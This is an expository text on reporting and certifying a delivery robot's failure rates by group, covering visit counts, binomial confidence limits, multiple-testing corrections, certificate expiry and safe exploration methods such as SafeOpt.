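### Using a borrowed set as a working assumption

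An infinite prediction set accurately reflects the lack of data, but a robot can't plan a route around a pedestrian who might be anywhere. It will stop or take a detour, so the visit count won't grow. A finite set based on a stated assumption at least gives the engineers a prediction to test, and it may give them a basis for planning supervised visits.

They can also state how much similarity they are assuming. Suppose a fixed threshold covers 90% of outcomes on easier ground, and the probability of any range of scores differs by at most d between that ground and crossings. Coverage at crossings is then at least 90% minus d. If d is 20 percentage points, for example, coverage is at least 70%. They cannot estimate d from the pavement data, but a reader can judge whether the chosen value is plausible and work out how much lower coverage could be if the true difference is larger.

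The assumption is easier to defend when a group has few visits for a reason unrelated to its difficulty. If the company has just started delivering in a new district, the crossings there may well resemble those in the old one. But if the robot has been detouring around a group because it has failed there, borrowed data can help the company plan the first supervised visits but cannot be used to certify the group.

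## Reporting visit counts and marking groups as uncertified

A company that can't certify its robot at crossings can still accurately report what it knows about crossings. The visiting run and the avoiding run both have an average loss of about 5% and a certified maximum of 5.02%, so a reader needs other figures to tell them apart.

### What to report for each group

The visit count is the most important figure, but only informative visits count towards a bound. If the avoiding robot waited for an empty road at four of its ten crossings, only the other six are evidence about its usual way of crossing. Six visits without a failure give an upper limit of 39% on the failure rate, compared with 26% for ten.

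A reader also needs to know how many opportunities the robot declined. If the robot's routes contained only ten crossings and it entered all of them, crossings are rare there. If it entered ten out of 20,000, it selected those ten, and they were probably easier than the rest. The robot has to log its detours to provide this number, because the visit count excludes the stretches it avoids.

An interval is hard to interpret without knowing the method used to compute it. For ten crossings without a failure, the upper limit is 26% if the engineers fixed the number of crossings in advance, and 56% if the results could have influenced when the robot stopped. The bootstrap, another common method, gives 0%. It resamples the recorded rounds and measures how much the failure rate varies between samples, but every sample drawn from ten crossings without a failure has a failure rate of zero.

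The date of the last visit shows whether the robot is still learning about the group and how much conditions may have changed since. The entry policy determines which crossings the evidence covers. If the robot sometimes entered at random, the engineers should also record the probability of entry, which they need for reweighting.

The next table shows all of this for both runs, assuming that the robot's shortest routes included 20,000 crossings, every visit was informative, and the avoiding robot had no failures at its ten crossings. The limits are exact binomial, with 95% confidence on each side, widened so that they hold at every visit count. The highest acceptable failure rate is 5%.

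| | Visiting run, crossings | Visiting run, pavement | Avoiding run, crossings | Avoiding run, pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 8,163 | 91,837 | 10 | 99,990 |
| Informative visits | 8,163 | 91,837 | 10 | 99,990 |
| Opportunities declined | 11,837 | 0 | 19,990 | 0 |
| Failures | 4,082 | 918 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Limits on the failure rate | 47% to 53% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0% to 56% | 4.5% to 5.5% |
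| Last visit | round 99,991 | round 100,000 | round 9,412 | round 100,000 |
| Entry policy | enter if the dial is high enough | always enter | enter if the planner expects few pedestrians | always enter |
| Status | failing | certified | uncertified | uncertified |

This list of items is not a published standard. It follows from the bounds and the conditions under which they hold.

### What existing schemes ask for

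*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes that developers release a one- or two-page document, called a model card, with each machine learning model. The card reports results by group and by combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible. Developers also list the factors likely to affect performance and the factors they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. The paper suggests that they also check whether any relevant group is missing from the evaluation data.

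The suggested contents do not include the number of cases in each group. The sample card for a smile detector reports 95% intervals from the bootstrap, which gives 0% for ten clean crossings.

*Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) proposes Fairness Cards, which would require results for each group, whereas model cards only recommend them. Developers would also have to report refusals and evaluation dates, which correspond to a sequential decision-maker's declined opportunities and the date of its last visit.

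Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies that test automated vehicles to report every year how often the safety driver took over because of a technology failure or another concern. The reports give the mileage, which exceeded nine million miles in the year to November 2025, and describe where and under what conditions these "disengagements" happened. To calculate a failure rate for rain, a reader would also need the mileage driven in rain.

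California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, lists vehicle miles travelled, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the data companies must report. Inside Global Tech explains that the exact duties depend on the type of permit. The DMV's statement of reasons records that stakeholders wanted to replace disengagement reports, which they feared would include many routine handovers, with reports of system failures that affect driving. Reporting only these failures makes each one more meaningful, but the count still needs to be paired with the corresponding mileage.

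The rules also set a minimum amount of testing, which Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks* reports as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, first with a safety driver and then again without one. These minimums count total miles, and 50,000 miles could include very few in fog, so a claim about driving in fog needs its own mileage figure.

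### Certified, failing or uncertified

In the table, a group is certified if the upper limit on its failure rate is below the acceptable rate, failing if the lower limit is above the acceptable rate, and uncertified otherwise.

Suppose the engineers fix the number of crossings at ten in advance and the acceptable failure rate is 5%. With three or more failures, the lower limit on the failure rate is at least 8.7%, so the engineers mark crossings as failing. With two or fewer, they mark crossings as uncertified. Ten visits are too few to certify crossings, whatever the result, because certification takes at least 59.

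A group can be uncertified even with many visits. In the avoiding run, clear pavement has 99,990 visits but is still uncertified because its failure rate is so close to 5% that the limits lie on both sides of 5%. The robot could make clear pavement certifiable by driving a little more carefully there, but at crossings it needs more visits.

A group with no visits is always uncertified. "No failures observed" is true of a crossing type the robot has entered 8,000 times without a failure, and also of one it has never entered. For the second type, any failure rate from 0% to 100% fits the data equally well. Its recorded rate is zero divided by zero, and software that displays this as zero will rank the empty group among the safest.

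The three-way rule follows from the confidence limits. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes a closely related method that "certifies" groups for which a model performs adequately and "flags" groups for which it performs badly. The method needs only the model's predictions and the true outcomes for cases not used in training.

One test certified the coverage of 90% prediction sets on 4,000 synthetic data points. The groups were 1,275 intervals of the input, which ranged from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, coverage was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2.

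Many groups with adequate coverage remain uncertified under such a rule, so "uncertified" does not mean "failing". In a related experiment with 1,600 data points, Cherian and Candès certified only 6% of the intervals whose coverage actually reached the required level.

Their method would not help with crossings in the avoiding run. To keep the calculation stable, they treat groups below a chosen share of the data (1% in their experiments) differently. Below that threshold, the margin grows with the inverse square of the group's share, so a group with 0.01% of the data has a margin 10,000 times as wide as one with 1%. The guarantee is also exact only for large samples. With 400 data points, one experiment produced a false certificate in 17% of trials, although the permitted rate was 10%.

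### Testing many groups at once

As with candidate policies, some groups will pass by chance if the engineers test enough of them. If a robot fails at just over 5% of visits in each of 50 independent groups, the probability that at least one group passes the 59-visit test is 92%. With 1,000 such groups, nearly 50 would pass.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability by the number of groups. To certify a failure rate below 5% without a single failure, each of G groups then needs

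n ≥ ln(0.05/G) / ln(0.95)

visits. The probability of even one false certificate is then at most 5%, whether or not the groups overlap.

| Groups tested | Clean visits needed in each | Total visits if no groups overlap | Chance that a group with a 1% failure rate passes | Visits to estimate each rate to within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 55% | 738 |
| 2 | 72 | 144 | 48% | 877 |
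| 50 | 135 | 6,750 | 26% | 1,521 |
| 1,000 | 194 | 194,000 | 14% | 2,120 |

With a thousand groups, each group needs only about three times as many visits as a single group would, but the total is almost twice as many visits as the robot makes in its run. Good groups also become less likely to pass. To avoid this, the engineers can plan in advance a longer test that allows a few failures.

Cherian and Candès get narrower margins by accounting for overlap between groups. They resample the data many times, record the largest error across all groups in each sample, and base the margins on those maxima. Two groups that share most of their rounds tend to have similar errors, so covering both requires margins only slightly wider than covering one.

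For flags, they accept a weaker guarantee that limits the expected share of wrong flags. They applied it to data on 6,781 people from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Allowing 10% of flags to be false, they flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 for a false positive rate at least five percentage points above average. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) aims for the same kind of guarantee with a different test.

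Cherian and Candès choose the weaker guarantee because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. That is reasonable for an audit that people follow up, but riskier for a robot that responds to a "failing" label by taking detours, because a false flag may then never be corrected.

The online bounds for arbitrary sequences need no such correction because they hold for every group with certainty. In the running example, the bound from Bharti and colleagues becomes informative at 32 visits with two groups, 38 with fifty groups and 43 with a thousand groups.

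### Fixing the groups in advance

Suppose a robot has entered 200 crossings by day without a failure and none after dark. If the company reports the two groups separately, daytime crossings are certified at the 5% limit and crossings after dark are uncertified. If it merges them into "crossings", the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.5% and the whole group appears certified. The figures are accurate, but the report no longer shows that none of the crossings were after dark.

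Mitchell and colleagues describe a court case with the same structure. In 1976, Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost a lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all White women and the factory workers were all Black men. Because there were plenty of women and plenty of Black people, counting each group separately did not reveal that Black women were missing.

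This problem is known as fairness gerrymandering, after *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). That paper's unfairness measure multiplies a group's disparity by its share of the population, so an audit, like BatchMVP, can overlook a tiny group in which the system always fails.

Reporting every possible combination is not practical either. If a group definition can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no features, there are about 59,000 groups. The Bonferroni correction would require only 273 clean visits in each, but most narrow groups would have few visits or none. Searching for the worst group is also difficult, because it is equivalent to a learning problem that researchers believe is intractable for all but the simplest kinds of groups, as *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) recounts.

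A practical compromise is to publish a list of groups before collecting the data and to report every group on it, including those with zero visits. The company can still change the list, as long as it dates the change and keeps reporting the old groups alongside the new ones.

If the engineers discover a new group by looking at the results, they need fresh visits to certify it. Cherian and Candès suggest a similar procedure for flagging, which uses one part of the data to find groups and the other to test them. The engineers can also fix a very large collection of groups in advance and compute limits that hold for all of them at once. They can then pick out any of these groups after seeing the results, but the limits will be wider.

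### How old visits lose force

The confidence limits assume that the risk at a crossing stays the same from visit to visit. Over months this becomes doubtful, because traffic changes, cameras get dirty, and a software update may change how the robot crosses. Mitchell and colleagues compare two versions of a tool that detects toxic comments. The first did poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version performed much more evenly, so the old version's results were a poor guide to the new one's.

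The engineers can give a certificate an expiry date by assuming a maximum rate of change. Suppose the failure rate at crossings can rise by at most half a percentage point a month. With 299 clean crossings, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.0%, so the claim that the rate is below 5% holds for about eight months after the last visit. With 59 clean crossings, the limit is 4.95%, and the claim expires after three days. The engineers have to justify the assumed rate of change from other evidence, because old visits contain no information about later changes.

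They can also count only the visits in a window of recent rounds, as Lamaakal and colleagues do. With a window of 20,000 rounds, the visiting robot has about 1,630 crossings at the end of its run, while the avoiding robot, which last entered a crossing in round 9,412, has none. To keep a group certified with 59 clean visits per window, a robot must enter one of that group's crossings every 339 rounds on average.

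A shorter window follows changes faster but contains fewer visits, so its limits are wider. A "failing" label can also become outdated. If the engineers have updated the pedestrian model to improve it, earlier failures are weak evidence against the new version, and the group should go back to uncertified until the robot has new visits.

### What an uncertified robot should do

When the robot reaches an uncertified crossing, it can refuse to enter, hand over to an operator, use a backup system, or go ahead under supervision. The best choice depends on how bad the worst outcome would be.

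Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, give a formula that makes this precise. Suppose a prediction set misses the outcome with probability at most α. For a given action, let a be the worst loss if the outcome is inside the set and b the worst loss if it is outside. If b is larger than a, the highest possible expected loss is

a + α(b − a).

Suppose none of the predicted pedestrian positions is in the robot's way, so crossing has a loss of 0 if the prediction is right and at most 1 if it is wrong. Calling an operator always has a loss of 0.2 because of the delay. With certified coverage of 90%, the worst expected loss from crossing is 0.1, so the robot should cross. Without certified coverage, the miscoverage rate α could be as high as 1, which raises the worst expected loss from crossing to 1, so the robot should call the operator. The two actions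 have the same worst expected loss at 80% coverage.

The formula requires a coverage guarantee for the particular context, but a group certificate only guarantees coverage on average over the group. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge a similar gap in their method, and when only marginal coverage is available, they justify the method by experiment.

The choice also affects what the engineers learn, because they see the robot itself cross only on supervised visits. Counting every intervention by the supervisor as a failure gives them a cautious estimate of how well the robot would cross alone.

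The controller by Lamaakal and colleagues abstains or hands over whenever its upper bound on recent risk is too high, which can result from many failures or from too few labels. With its margin and a 20% threshold, the controller needs 173 labels to pass this check even if there are no failures.

The immediate response can reasonably be the same for a failing group and an uncertified one, but more labels help an uncertified group, while a failing one needs a better model or a different way of crossing. The controller partly accounts for this difference by requesting more labels when its margin is wide compared with the gap between the recorded risk and the threshold.

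### When the label keeps itself in place

A new group starts with zero visits, so it is uncertified. If the robot stays out of every uncertified group, it never enters the new one. The uncertified label remains accurate, but only because the robot never makes the visits that could change it.

A group that the robot handles well can also get stuck without a certificate. Suppose the robot fails at only 1% of crossings, and crossings have just been certified after 59 visits without a failure. There is a 28% chance that it fails in any of the next 33 visits. If it does, the upper limit on the failure rate rises above 5% again, because a record with one failure needs at least 93 visits. The robot then avoids crossings, although its true failure rate is well below 5% and a few more visits without a failure might be enough to show it. The same can happen when the robot seldom meets a certified group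 and the evidence for that group expires.

Regulators face a similar difficulty. In November 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", so its decision is closer to "failing" than to "uncertified". But while the cars stay off those freeways, they collect no new data there. Evidence for lifting the ban has to come from freeways elsewhere, simulation or any supervised tests the DMV permits.

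The company therefore needs a way to remove the "uncertified" label. For each uncertified group, it can set a quota of supervised visits, a rule for pausing them and a date for the next decision. At five supervised crossings a week, a group can reach 59 visits in twelve weeks. If even supervised visits are too dangerous, the company should say that it has excluded the group, so that nobody expects the group to be certified eventually.

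### Certified sets that grow

Safe Bayesian optimisation can extend a certificate step by step. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems in which a bad trial does harm. One application was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries without causing pain.

SafeOpt needs a few settings known to be safe and a limit L on how quickly safety can change between similar settings. It then repeats the following steps:

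1. A statistical model estimates upper and lower limits on the safety score of each setting from the trials so far.
2. A new setting joins the certified set if the lower limit at some certified setting, minus L times the distance between the two, still meets the safety threshold.
3. Among the certified settings, the algorithm considers those that might be the best and those that might allow the set to grow, called expanders.
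4. It tries the one with the widest interval.

The algorithm tries only settings in the certified set. If its assumptions are correct, every setting it tries is safe with high probability. "Safe" here refers to the average result at a setting, so a single trial can still go badly.

Suppose the delivery robot is allowed to fail at no more than 5% of crossings, and each additional pedestrian adds at most one percentage point to its failure rate. If the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% at crossings with two pedestrians, crossings with up to four are certified. If visits to crossings with four pedestrians then lower the limit there from 5% to 3.8%, crossings with five are certified too.

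Expansion can stop before it reaches every safe group. If the true failure rate at crossings with five pedestrians is 4.2%, even unlimited visits to those crossings can only show that the rate with six is at most 5.2%, so crossings with six remain uncertified even if their true rate is 4.5%. Sui and colleagues show that this applies to any algorithm that relies on the same starting set, L and accuracy. Certifying such groups requires evidence from outside the procedure, such as supervised visits that provide a new starting point.

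In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints and to contexts that the system cannot choose, such as the weather or its battery level. They used it to tune the controller of a small drone and to transfer what it had learned to other flying speeds. The method guarantees good settings for a particular context only once that context has occurred often enough.

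*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) certifies a state only if it is safe and the robot can reach it safely and return safely, since a robot can get stuck in a state that is itself safe. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this to movements with random results and keeps two sets of states, one based on pessimistic estimates and one on optimistic estimates. States only in the optimistic set roughly correspond to uncertified groups.

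In the original SafeOpt, the certified set can only grow, because the method assumes that the risk at each setting never changes. A delivery company that used it for years would have to add its own rule for when certifications expire.
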